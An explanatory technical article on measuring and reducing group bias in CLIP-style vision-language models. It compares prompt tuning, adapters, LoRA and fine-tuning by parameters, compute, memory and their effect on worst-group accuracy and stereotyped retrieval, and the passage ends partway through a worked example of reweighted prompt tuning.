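# Debiasing vision-language models by prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning: cost, data needs and effects on the worst-served groups

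## What is group bias in a vision-language model, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images paired with text. The best-known one is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, which developers use to label, search and sort pictures without training a new classifier for each job. CLIP and similar models are often accurate on average but fail far more often on some kinds of picture than on others, such as a gull in front of a forest or a man with blond hair. They can also match a phrase like "a dishonest person" more closely to faces of one gender than to faces of the other. Researchers call both faults bias. Most attempts to correct them after pretraining train a few input vectors (prompt tuning), a small added module (an adapter) or the model's own weights (fine-tuning).

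### Zero-shot classification

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones.

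To classify pictures, a user writes one description per class, such as "A photo of a waterbird." and "A photo of a landbird." The text encoder turns the description of class $c$ into a class embedding $v_c$, the image encoder turns the picture $x$ into an embedding $u$, and the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\cos(u, v_{c'})/\tau)}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, which is the class whose embedding makes the smallest angle with the image embedding. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply probability concentrates on that class. At the usual CLIP value of 0.01, a class whose cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable.

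This is zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled examples from the task. The best model that Radford and colleagues trained reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, matching a ResNet-50 network trained on 1.28 million labelled images. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

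Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, give a geometric explanation of why a model can fail on part of a class. Images of one class can form clusters that lie far apart in the embedding space. When one cluster is close to the correct class embedding and another is not, the model labels the first well and the second badly.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

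A spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data without defining it. The standard example is water behind a waterbird. A group is one combination of attribute and class, $g = (a, y)$, so two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends the definition to several attributes at once, so two classes with three two-valued attributes make 16 groups.

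Write $\text{Acc}_g$ for the share of test images in group $g$ that the model labels correctly, and $p_g$ for that group's share of the training data. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

and the robustness gap is the first minus the second, in percentage points. Some papers state the same quantities as errors, in which case the worst group is the one with the maximum.

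The choice of weights $p_g$ can change the average accuracy considerably, as the most common benchmark shows. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. To estimate average accuracy on data as skewed as the training set, they weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

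Now take a classifier that uses only the background and ignores the bird. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, 4,795 images in all. The classifier is right on every image in the first and last of these groups and wrong on every image in the other two. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{3498 + 1057}{4795} = 95.0\%$$

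with a worst-group accuracy of 0% and a gap of 95 points. If one counts each image of the balanced test set once instead, the same classifier scores exactly 50% (2,897 of 5,794). So a reader who compares average accuracies between papers has to know which average each paper uses. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group has a lower weighted average than the background rule, and a gap of zero.

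### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur in this literature. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits; the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. MetaShift, in the version that matters most here, has cats and dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the attribute. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, list the training images in each group:

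| Benchmark | Attribute agrees with the label | Attribute conflicts with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land 3,498; waterbirds on water 1,057 | landbirds on water 184; waterbirds on land 56 |
| CelebA | blond women 22,880; non-blond men 66,874 | non-blond women 71,629; blond men 1,387 |
| MetaShift | indoor cats 630; outdoor dogs 635 | indoor dogs 402; outdoor cats 153 |

The shortcut in CelebA differs from the one in Waterbirds. Labeling every woman blond and every man not blond is correct for only 55% of the training images, because most of the women are not blond either. But only 2% of the men are blond, so a model that never labels a man blond loses less than one point of average accuracy. Models are therefore likely to mislabel blond men, who are usually the worst group.

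CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one face changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a point, and the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 2.2 points. Differences of a point or two between methods on CelebA therefore mean little. MetaShift's test set is worse, with only 65 outdoor cats. Its imbalance is also much milder, so a rule that uses only the scene gets about 70% average accuracy.

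Scores from different versions of MetaShift are also not comparable. *MetaShift* (2022) was originally a large collection of object classes in many contexts, from which researchers can build their own benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues use the indoor/outdoor version from *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of methods for this kind of shift. *HSFM* (2026) instead trains on cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, then tests on cats and dogs on shelves, a background absent from training.

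The groups in BREEDS Living-17 are the species or breeds within 17 broad animal classes, and there is no misleading background. *BREEDS* (2020) describes the original design, in which a model trains on four subclasses per class (such as baboons and howler monkeys among the primates) and is tested on four new ones (such as siamangs and capuchins). Zhang and Ré changed this by adding 5% of the images from each new subclass to the training data and measuring accuracy on all the subclasses. They describe the training groups as balanced, with 1,009 to 1,076 images each, but that range can hardly cover the added subclasses, since 5% of an ImageNet class is about 65 images.

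### The size of the zero-shot gap

CLIP never trained on any of these skewed training sets, but it does not escape their shortcuts. Zhang and Ré tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks, seven of images and two of text. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, zero-shot CLIP averaged 86.7% on Living-17 but got 6.0% on the worst group, a gap of 80.7 points. (The paper's introduction places this result on CelebA, but its tables put CelebA's gap at 7.9 points.) On Waterbirds, the same model averaged 92.2% and got 36.6% on the worst group. The gaps remained with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, at 61.6 points on Waterbirds and 82.6 on Living-17.

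The Living-17 figure is easy to over-read because the benchmark has 136 subclasses, and CLIP only has to assign one of them to the wrong animal to get a low worst-group score. ImageNet supplies 50 validation images per class, so 6.0% probably means that CLIP classified three of the 50 correctly. The Waterbirds result is more informative because the failure covers a large and recognisable part of a class. Exact zero-shot scores also vary between papers, which use different prompts.

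### Bias as stereotyped association

The second sense of bias concerns queries that have no right answer. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, start from neutral text queries such as "a photo of a good person", which should be unrelated to anyone's demographic group. They define a model as unbiased if its similarity scores for such a query have similar distributions across genders or ethnicities. They grant that some associations are legitimate, so a search for 19th-century dockworkers should return mostly men. The method takes as given which queries count as neutral, though this is a value judgement.

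Their measures come from research on search engines. Rank a set of face images by similarity to the query and take the top $k$. For an attribute value $a$, such as "female", let $P_a^k$ be its share of the top $k$ and $P_a$ its desired share. Then

$$\text{Skew}_a@k = \ln \frac{P_a^k}{P_a}, \qquad \text{MaxSkew}@k = \max_a \text{Skew}_a@k$$

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper on LinkedIn's search for job candidates, interprets MaxSkew as the largest unfair advantage any attribute value receives. If the desired split between men and women is even and 60 of the top 100 faces are male, MaxSkew@100 is $\ln(0.6/0.5) \approx 0.18$, compared with a perfect score of 0.

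MaxSkew depends on a single cut-off and ignores the order above it. Normalised discounted cumulative KL divergence (NDKL) covers the whole ranking. At each position $i$ it compares $D_i$, the mix of attribute values among the first $i$ results, with the desired mix $D$, and it gives early positions more weight:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\, d_{KL}(D_i \,\|\, D), \qquad Z = \sum_i \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

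Here $d_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. NDKL never reaches zero when the target is an even gender split, because the first result is always a single person.

On FairFace, a collection of face images labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, Berg and colleagues found a gender MaxSkew@1000 of 0.197 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.233 for CLIP ViT-B/16. If the target is an even gender split, 0.233 corresponds to about 63% of the top thousand results being of one gender. These figures are averages over many queries, so the skew for a single query may be much larger. They also tried WEAT, an older test of association between word embeddings, but dropped it because small changes in a query's wording changed the result too much.

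Vision-language assistants, which join a language model to an image encoder and answer questions in text, need another measure because they produce no ranking. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open-source assistants on 5,000 pictures of adults, balanced by gender. The assistants were asked whether each person had a certain trait, skill or occupation, and could choose yes, no or unsure. The study excluded pictures that revealed a person's job, because differences between occupations could otherwise be mistaken for differences between genders. For each trait, it used a t-test to compare the mean probability of "yes" for men and for women, and counted the trait as biased if $p < 0.001$. The bias score is the share of traits counted as biased. Every assistant scored above 65% on personality traits, and the two worst scored 95%.

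That score counts differences regardless of their size. With hundreds of pictures per gender, even a small difference can pass the test, so two assistants with the same score may differ a lot in how strongly they stereotype. The researchers therefore also report the difference in mean probability, which shows that words like "moody" and "arrogant" went more to men.

A model can do well on worst-group accuracy and badly on these measures, or the reverse. Suppose a model labels every CelebA portrait correctly, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. Of the training portraits it labels blond, 94% are of women, which is a skew of 0.63 against an even target. Hair colour is not a neutral query, but the example shows that worst-group accuracy rewards correct answers in each group, while skew rewards equal shares across groups. Classifying hair perfectly also doesn't determine how the same model ranks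 faces for "a criminal", which involves a different text embedding. Conversely, Berg and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy the parity criterion by giving every image the same score, which makes it useless as a classifier.

### Ordinary training, group balancing and GroupDRO

All three families of repair have to minimise some loss, and most of them choose among the same few objectives. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set. With $\hat{L}_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$, $n_g$ for its size and $n$ for the size of the whole set, that is

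$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or 1.2%, in average accuracy, so a model can misclassify all of them and lose only about 1.2 percentage points.

Group-balanced sampling draws from each of the $m$ groups with probability $1/m$ instead of $n_g/n$, the group's share of the data. In Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. Weighting the losses can give the same balance, as can discarding images until all groups match the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

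GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues make this practical with a weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it, computes the loss $\ell$, and updates

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell), \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$$

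where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Groups with high loss gain weight exponentially. If one group's loss stays at 2.0 and another's at 0.1, then with $\eta_q = 0.01$ a hundred updates to each make the first group's weight 6.7 times the second's. Earlier versions jumped straight to the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that unstable. Balanced sampling fixes the weights in advance by group size, while GroupDRO adjusts them to how hard each group turns out to be.

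Neither objective helps much if the network can memorise its training set, because every group's loss then goes to zero and there is nothing left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to convergence on CelebA and got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with both ordinary training and GroupDRO. Strong weight penalties or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy. With those settings tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for balanced sampling and 91.4% for GroupDRO, while average accuracy was 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.5% respectively. On CelebA the worst-group figures, in the same order, were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%.

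Researchers disagree about how much GroupDRO adds beyond plain balancing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling or reweighting did as well as more elaborate methods and trained faster. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. Waterbirds has relatively many rare-group examples for making that choice. According to the counts in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), its validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as its training set.

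## What does each family train, and what does that cost?

Every objective described so far is a loss minimised over $\theta$, the parameters that training may change. Prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning differ in which parameters they train, and papers on efficient debiasing usually compare them by how many they train. That count matters for storage but is a poor guide to training compute, because a method that trains 8,192 parameters may need a pass through a large encoder at every step, while one that trains 263,424 needs none.

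### The linear probe

The linear probe is the baseline that takes the least compute to train. It is a matrix $W$ with one column per class, and it scores an image by $W^\top u$, where $u$ is a precomputed embedding from the frozen image encoder. CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so a two-class probe has 2,048 trainable parameters. Zhu and colleagues instead train a probe on the four groups in Waterbirds, which takes 4,096 parameters. They then sum the weight vectors of the groups within each class, so the final classifier has 2,048.

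### Prompts

Text prompt tuning replaces the hand-written words around a class name with $M$ trainable vectors. In CoOp, the standard version for CLIP, the prompt for class $c$ is

$$t_c = [V_1, V_2, \dots, V_M, \text{CLASS}_c]$$

where $\text{CLASS}_c$ is the frozen word embedding of the class name. The text encoder turns $t_c$ into a class embedding, and classification proceeds as in the zero-shot case. Training changes only the $V$s. If each has $d$ entries and all classes share them, that makes $M \times d$ numbers. Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, use 16 vectors, which comes to 8,192 numbers on CLIP ResNet-50 ($d = 512$) and 12,288 on ViT-L/14 ($d = 768$). Longer prompts seem to add little, since *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) found that accuracy levelled off at about 16 vectors.

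In *GroupCoOp*, Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025) learn a separate prompt for each group. They report 4,096 trained parameters on CLIP ResNet-50, or 0.016% of a ResNet-50, but the true figures are probably twice as large. They use four 512-entry vectors for each of the four groups in Waterbirds, so the method should train $4 \times 4 \times 512 = 8{,}192$ parameters, or 0.032%. A count of 4,096 would fit two vectors per group, or four vectors in total of the image embedding's width. The difference hardly matters next to encoders with tens of millions of weights.

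Visual prompt tuning usually places $L$ trainable vectors alongside the patch vectors at the input of each of the image encoder's $N$ transformer layers. For an encoder of width $D$, this adds $L \times N \times D$ trainable parameters. Phan and colleagues used 10 vectors in each of the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 of width 768, which adds 92,160 parameters. A two-class output layer brings the total to roughly the 94,000 they report. This model was an ordinary image classifier; on CLIP, they tuned text prompts. A simpler form of visual prompt tuning trains a single pattern of pixels that is the same for every image.

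Some prompt methods have many more parameters than others. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) reports 3.56 million for MaPLe, which inserts prompts into several layers of both encoders, and 0.25 million for its own method.

### Adapters

The adapters in most debiasing work sit on top of the embeddings. Zhang and Ré use a network with one narrow hidden layer,

$$f(u) = W_2^\top\, \sigma(W_1^\top u), \qquad W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{D \times H},\; W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times D}$$

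where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The output has the same size as the input and takes its place in zero-shot classification. With $D = 1{,}024$ and $H = 128$, the two matrices hold 262,144 numbers. The reported total is 263,424, and the missing 1,280 fit one bias per output and a batch-normalisation layer, which has two numbers per hidden unit:

$$2 \times 1{,}024 \times 128 + 1{,}024 + 2 \times 128 = 263{,}424$$

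The same calculation for ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, gives 197,632 parameters, which matches their figure. Their contrastive adapter has the same shape as an ordinary adapter and differs only in its training loss.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) puts the new numbers inside the model. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, describe the standard form. For a frozen weight matrix $W \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k}$, training learns two thin matrices and the layer computes

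$$(W + BA)\,x, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll \min(d, k)$$

A rank-$r$ update to a $d \times k$ weight matrix trains $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a 768 × 768 matrix at rank 16, that is 24,576 instead of 589,824. Implementations usually apply the update to the query and value matrices of each attention layer. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) used rank 16 in both CLIP encoders and trained 4.4 million numbers, including the layer-normalisation weights.

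### Partial and full fine-tuning

Partial fine-tuning updates some of the pretrained weights and freezes the rest. Debiasing papers mostly update the projection layers, which map the image encoder's last features into the shared space. For CLIP ResNet-50, both Phan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues report 14,789,632 parameters. This is exactly the size of the encoder's final attention-pooling layer, which has three 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, one 2,048 × 1,024 matrix, their biases and 50 position vectors. On ViT-L/14, the projection is a single 1,024 × 768 matrix with 786,432 entries. Training the projection layers can therefore involve about 19 times as many parameters on ResNet-50 as on ViT-L/14. CoOPood, a hybrid, learns a prompt and projection layers together, and Kim and colleagues count 1,026,000 parameters for it.

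Full fine-tuning updates every weight, about 102 million in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The total usually quoted, 25,557,032, is for an ImageNet ResNet-50 classifier with 1,000 outputs, so papers that divide by it overstate the share of CLIP they train. CLIP's image encoder replaces the classifier's output layer with a large pooling layer and has about 38 million weights, and the text encoder has the rest. The contrastive adapter, for example, is 1.03% of an ImageNet ResNet-50 but about 0.26% of CLIP. The difference is greater for larger versions of CLIP. *RandLoRA* (2025) gives 151 million weights for ViT-B/32, 428 million for ViT-L/14 and about a billion for ViT-H/14.

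| Method | Numbers trained | Storage per task | What runs at every training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, two classes | 2,048 | 8 KB | the probe |
| Group prompts, four groups | 8,192 | 33 KB | text encoder |
| Visual prompts, ViT-B/16 | 92,160 | 0.4 MB | image encoder |
| Adapter on embeddings | 263,424 | 1.1 MB | the adapter |
| LoRA, both encoders, rank 16 | 4.4 million | 18 MB | both encoders |
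| Projection layers | 14.8 million | 59 MB | last image layer, if its inputs are saved |
| Full image encoder | about 38 million | 153 MB | image encoder |

Except where the table says otherwise, the counts are for CLIP ResNet-50. Storage assumes four bytes per number.

### Why the parameter count misleads

Computing the gradient for a trained parameter requires a backward pass through everything between that parameter and the loss. An adapter or probe sits after the encoder, so the encoder runs only once per image, before training starts. Embeddings for all 4,795 Waterbirds training images take up about 20 MB, and every epoch reads them from memory. However, randomly cropping or flipping images during training requires computing new embeddings.

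Saving features in advance also works for text prompts, but only for the images. Kim and colleagues save the image features once, but the prompts enter at the bottom of the text encoder, so each update needs a forward and a backward pass through all of it. The compute this takes depends on the number of prompts. On Waterbirds, they use four group prompts, so each step processes four short texts, regardless of the number of images in the batch. A 1,000-class task such as ImageNet needs 1,000 texts. As Zhu and colleagues say, linear probing takes less compute than prompt tuning, but the difference is modest on the usual debiasing benchmarks, which have two classes and four groups. It grows sharply with methods such as CoCoOp, which generate a different prompt for each image and so need a text pass for every image-class pair.

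Visual prompts and LoRA, by contrast, train parameters at or near the input of the image encoder, so training has to run every image in every batch forward through the encoder and pass gradients back. Projection layers have 14.8 million trained parameters, but the layers beneath them are frozen, so a developer could save the features those layers produce and train only the last layer. That should take less computation than training a visual prompt with 92,160 parameters.

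### Measured time and memory

Few debiasing papers report training times, so most measurements come from ordinary CLIP adaptation. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) reports times for CLIP ViT-B/16. LP++, a linear-probe method, took 2 minutes, and Tip-Adapter, which compares a new image with stored embeddings of labelled ones, took 4. An adapter took 9 minutes and LoRA took 19. Methods that backpropagate through CLIP, including full fine-tuning, took 17 to 21 minutes, so LoRA saved almost no time over updating every weight. Prompt learning was the slowest of all, but it probably wouldn't be on Waterbirds, which has two classes, because few-shot benchmarks tend to have dozens or hundreds.

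*Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for the gap between adapters and prompts: adapter methods compute the text features once, while CoOp recomputes them after each update. In its tests, the trained version of Tip-Adapter took 4.8 minutes for 20 epochs on ImageNet with 16 images per class, using one A100 GPU.

Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter took about 30 minutes to train for 100 epochs on Waterbirds, which has less than a third as many images. They used an older GPU, a P100, and their loss compares each chosen image with 2,048 others of its class and 2,048 from other classes, which presumably accounts for much of the time. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, so a full search takes at least four and a half hours. The same search would also multiply the compute needed for full fine-tuning,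 where each run already takes more.

The widest gap in training time and memory appears in *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which compared methods that learn new classes in stages. On one RTX 3090 and the same CLIP backbone, CODA-Prompt, which trains prompts for the image encoder, took 53 minutes and 15.5 GB of peak GPU memory. SimpleCIL, which builds its classifier from frozen embeddings, took 1.5 minutes and 0.9 GB. Neither is a debiasing method, but the comparison isolates the time and memory needed to run the encoder during training.

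Training fewer parameters reduces only part of the memory needed. Training stores the model's weights, the intermediate values that the backward pass reuses, one gradient per trained parameter, and whatever the optimiser keeps. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages per trained parameter. At four bytes per value, the gradients and averages take about 5.1 GB for all 428 million weights of CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with about 3 MB for the contrastive adapter.

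Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps no averages, which saves two-thirds of that 5.1 GB. In Mrabah and colleagues' experiments with 1 to 16 labelled images per class, full fine-tuning with SGD beat representative prompt and LoRA methods on average across 11 datasets, while full fine-tuning with Adam often fell far below zero-shot accuracy. Adding momentum, which stores one average, did not help. They measured accuracy over all test images, so their results don't show how SGD affects worst-group accuracy.

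LoRA removes most of the gradient and optimiser memory, but the frozen model must still be held in memory and run. This matters most for vision-language assistants, whose language models are much larger than CLIP. *Fine-Tuning of Transformer models with Frames* (2026) used LoRA to train five models on a set of written instructions, which took 126 to 363 minutes and 27 to 38 GiB of peak GPU memory, mostly for the frozen weights. Changing the low-rank method does little to reduce this memory, since *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri--Rao Product* (2025) found that nearly all the low-parameter methods it compared used similar amounts. Its LoRA runs took from 17 minutes to four hours per epoch, depending on the model. LoRA still makes some jobs possible, since Ding and colleagues calculate that the gradients alone for full fine-tuning of Llama-2 70B,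 a language model, take 130 GB at 16-bit precision.

### Storage, inference and access

Training fewer parameters saves storage. A developer who debiases one model for many tasks can keep a single frozen copy and add a small file per task. Phan and colleagues chose prompts for this reason. Their method has settings that trade the worst group's accuracy against the other groups', and each setting needs its own training run. Prompts add only 0.003% to CLIP's size per setting, whereas full fine-tuning needs a new copy of the encoder each time.

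At inference, most of the methods need about as much compute as zero-shot CLIP. A text prompt is fixed after training, so its class embeddings can be computed once, and classification then takes no more compute than a linear probe. An adapter adds about a quarter of a million multiplications per image, while the encoder uses billions. LoRA's $BA$ can be added to $W$ after training, which removes the extra pass. Methods that choose or generate prompts for each image need more compute. In the comparison above, CODA-Prompt took 9.6 ms per image and SimpleCIL took 3.0 ms.

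The timing tables leave out the work of re-embedding images for search. Visual prompts, LoRA in the image encoder and fine-tuning of that encoder all change the image embeddings, so the owner of a large photo archive has to run every picture through the new model. An adapter also changes the embeddings, but it can transform the stored vectors without seeing the pictures again. Text prompts leave the archive's embeddings unchanged.

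The last constraint is access to the model. Probes and embedding adapters need only embeddings, and Zhang and Ré designed their adapter for people who can get these from a company's API but can't see the model. Text prompt tuning needs the text encoder's weights, because an ordinary embedding API neither accepts arbitrary input vectors nor returns gradients, though the image embeddings can still come from an API. Visual prompts, LoRA and fine-tuning need the weights of whatever they change. CLIP's weights are public, so this constraint doesn't affect most of the experiments in this literature. With a closed model, only probes and embedding adapters are possible, and both can only use information that the embeddings already contain.

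## How does prompt tuning reduce group bias?

Prompt tuning reduces group bias only when the method keeps the encoders frozen and changes the loss, the number of prompts or the encoder that receives them. Plain CoOp minimises the average loss, which on some datasets leaves the worst group far worse off than a hand-written prompt does.

### Why plain CoOp learns the shortcut

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp because writing good prompts by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and a small change in wording can change accuracy considerably. CoOp comes in two versions, one with a single set of vectors shared by all classes and one with a separate set for each class. Both minimise

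$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $p$ is the zero-shot formula with the learned class embeddings in place of the hand-written ones. Each step makes the training images more similar to the prompt of their own class, relative to the other prompts. This is ordinary training, and the only thing unusual about it is that the trainable parameters are a few text vectors. It therefore rewards the shortcut in the same way.

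On CelebA, mislabelling every blond man lowers average accuracy by less than one point, so a prompt that makes it harder for any man to count as blond can lower the average loss. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot classification with CoOp prompt tuning on CLIP ViT-L/14. CoOp raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.4% but reduced worst-group accuracy from 82.9% to 23.9%. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by at least 30 points in all six models they tested, which included BLIP and ALIGN.

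Results on Waterbirds are mixed. On ViT-L/14, CoOp raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 58.4% in one paper, and Kim and colleagues report a rise from 25.7% to 76.8%. Zero-shot CLIP relies so heavily on the background in these images that even biased training on labelled birds helps. The gap between worst-group and average accuracy still stayed above 20 points in both papers, and with ALIGN, worst-group accuracy fell from 53.7% to 26.3%. On BREEDS Living-17, where no background misleads the model, CoOp raised worst-group accuracy from 6% to 72%. This fits the explanation that skewed data, rather than prompt tuning itself, harms the worst-served groups.

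A trained prompt is hard to check for such a shortcut by looking at it. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out that the prompt is a continuous vector, so nobody can read how its meaning has changed. If a "blond" prompt has come to mean "blond woman", the change shows up only in the accuracy for each group.

### Adversarial prompts

In 2022, Berg and colleagues used prompts to reduce the other sense of bias, stereotyped association in image search. They trained on ten queries of the form "A photo of a {} person", with adjectives such as good, evil, smart and dumb. CLIP ViT-B/16 gives each face a similarity score for each query. A small network, the adversary, predicts the person's gender from those ten scores alone, and if it succeeds, the scores depend on gender.

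Two trainable vectors go in front of every query, and training adjusts them to make the adversary fail. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's cross-entropy loss, the adversary minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ while the two vectors $V$ minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

The adversary trains alone for two epochs, then the adversary and the prompt take turns training for ten batches each. The method needs gender labels for the faces, but no class labels.

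The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$, is included because the first has a trivial solution. If every image gets the same score for every query, the adversary can only guess gender, and the model is useless for search. Two text vectors cannot change the image embeddings, but they can push all the queries towards a part of the text space where the difference between "smart" and "dumb" disappears along with the difference between men and women.

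$\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$ is the contrastive loss used to pretrain CLIP, computed here on ordinary photographs and captions from Flickr30k. If all scores in a batch of 256 are equal, the model gives each photograph's correct caption a probability of 1 in 256, and the loss is $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$, far above that of a working model. The loss therefore rises sharply if the vectors erase the meaning of the text, but hardly at all if they remove only the dependence on gender.

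The ablation shows the effect of each term. Recall@5 is the share of Flickr captions whose correct photograph is among the top five results.

| Loss used to train the two vectors | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP, no added vectors) | 0.233 | 0.104 | 85.9% |
| Adversarial only | 0.073 | 0.021 | 64.2% |
| Contrastive only | 0.247 | 0.104 | 90.6% |
| Both | 0.113 | 0.036 | 88.5% |

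Training with the adversarial loss alone reduced the two bias measures by 69% and 80%, but it also reduced retrieval quality by a quarter. Training with both the adversarial and contrastive losses reduced bias by 52% and 65%. If the target is an even gender split, the resulting MaxSkew of 0.113 means that about 56% of the top thousand faces are of one gender, compared with 63% before. Retrieval improved by 3%, but that figure overstates the benefit because the contrastive training uses captions from the same collection as the test. ImageNet accuracy, which the training did not target, fell by about 1%.

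Much of the quality loss in the second row comes from adding the prompt vectors, not from the adversary. When Berg and colleagues put two untrained vectors in front of the queries, recall dropped from 85.9% to 70.1% before any training, which is about 16 of the 22 points lost. The text encoder was not pretrained on such inputs, and the contrastive loss partly just repairs this drop.

The small number of trained parameters also mattered. Berg and colleagues applied the same adversarial loss, without the contrastive term, to the projection layers, to the text encoder and to more of the model. Gender MaxSkew rose from 0.233 to between 0.64 and 0.69. When the target is an even gender split, the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so the top thousand faces were almost all of one gender. A plausible reason is that the scores had nearly collapsed to a single value. Because a ranking depends only on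 order, a difference between men and women too small for the adversary to use could still determine the whole ranking.

A much simpler baseline, which deletes the embedding dimensions most informative about gender and needs no training, performed almost as well as the prompts. It cut MaxSkew by 48% but lost about three points of recall and less than one point of ImageNet accuracy.

### Reweighted prompts

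Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps CoOp's prompt and changes how much each training image counts. It needs to know which group an image belongs to, but annotators do not have to supply this, because CLIP guesses the background or gender by zero-shot classification. Let $N_g$ be the number of images in group $g$ and $\bar p_g$ the average probability that the current model gives to the correct class in that group. The weight per image is

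$$\hat w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\right]$$

The factor $1/N_g$ balances the groups by size, and the exponential gives more weight to groups that the model currently gets wrong. When $\eta = 0$, only the balancing remains. DPT then divides each weight by the total weight of its class, $\sum_k \hat w_k N_k$ over the groups $k$ in that class, so that both classes count equally.

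Take the two groups of waterbirds in the training set, 56 on land and 1,057 on water. Suppose the model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.4 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and set $\eta = 5$. The unnormalised weights are

$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.6}}{56} = 0.359, \qquad \frac{e^{5 \times 0.1}}{1057} = 0.00156$$

The class total is $56 \times 0.359 + 1057 \times 0.00156 = 21.7$. Dividing by it gives final weights of 0.0165 for each waterbird on land and 0.000072 for each waterbird on water, a ratio of 230. Balancing by group size alone would give a ratio of 19.

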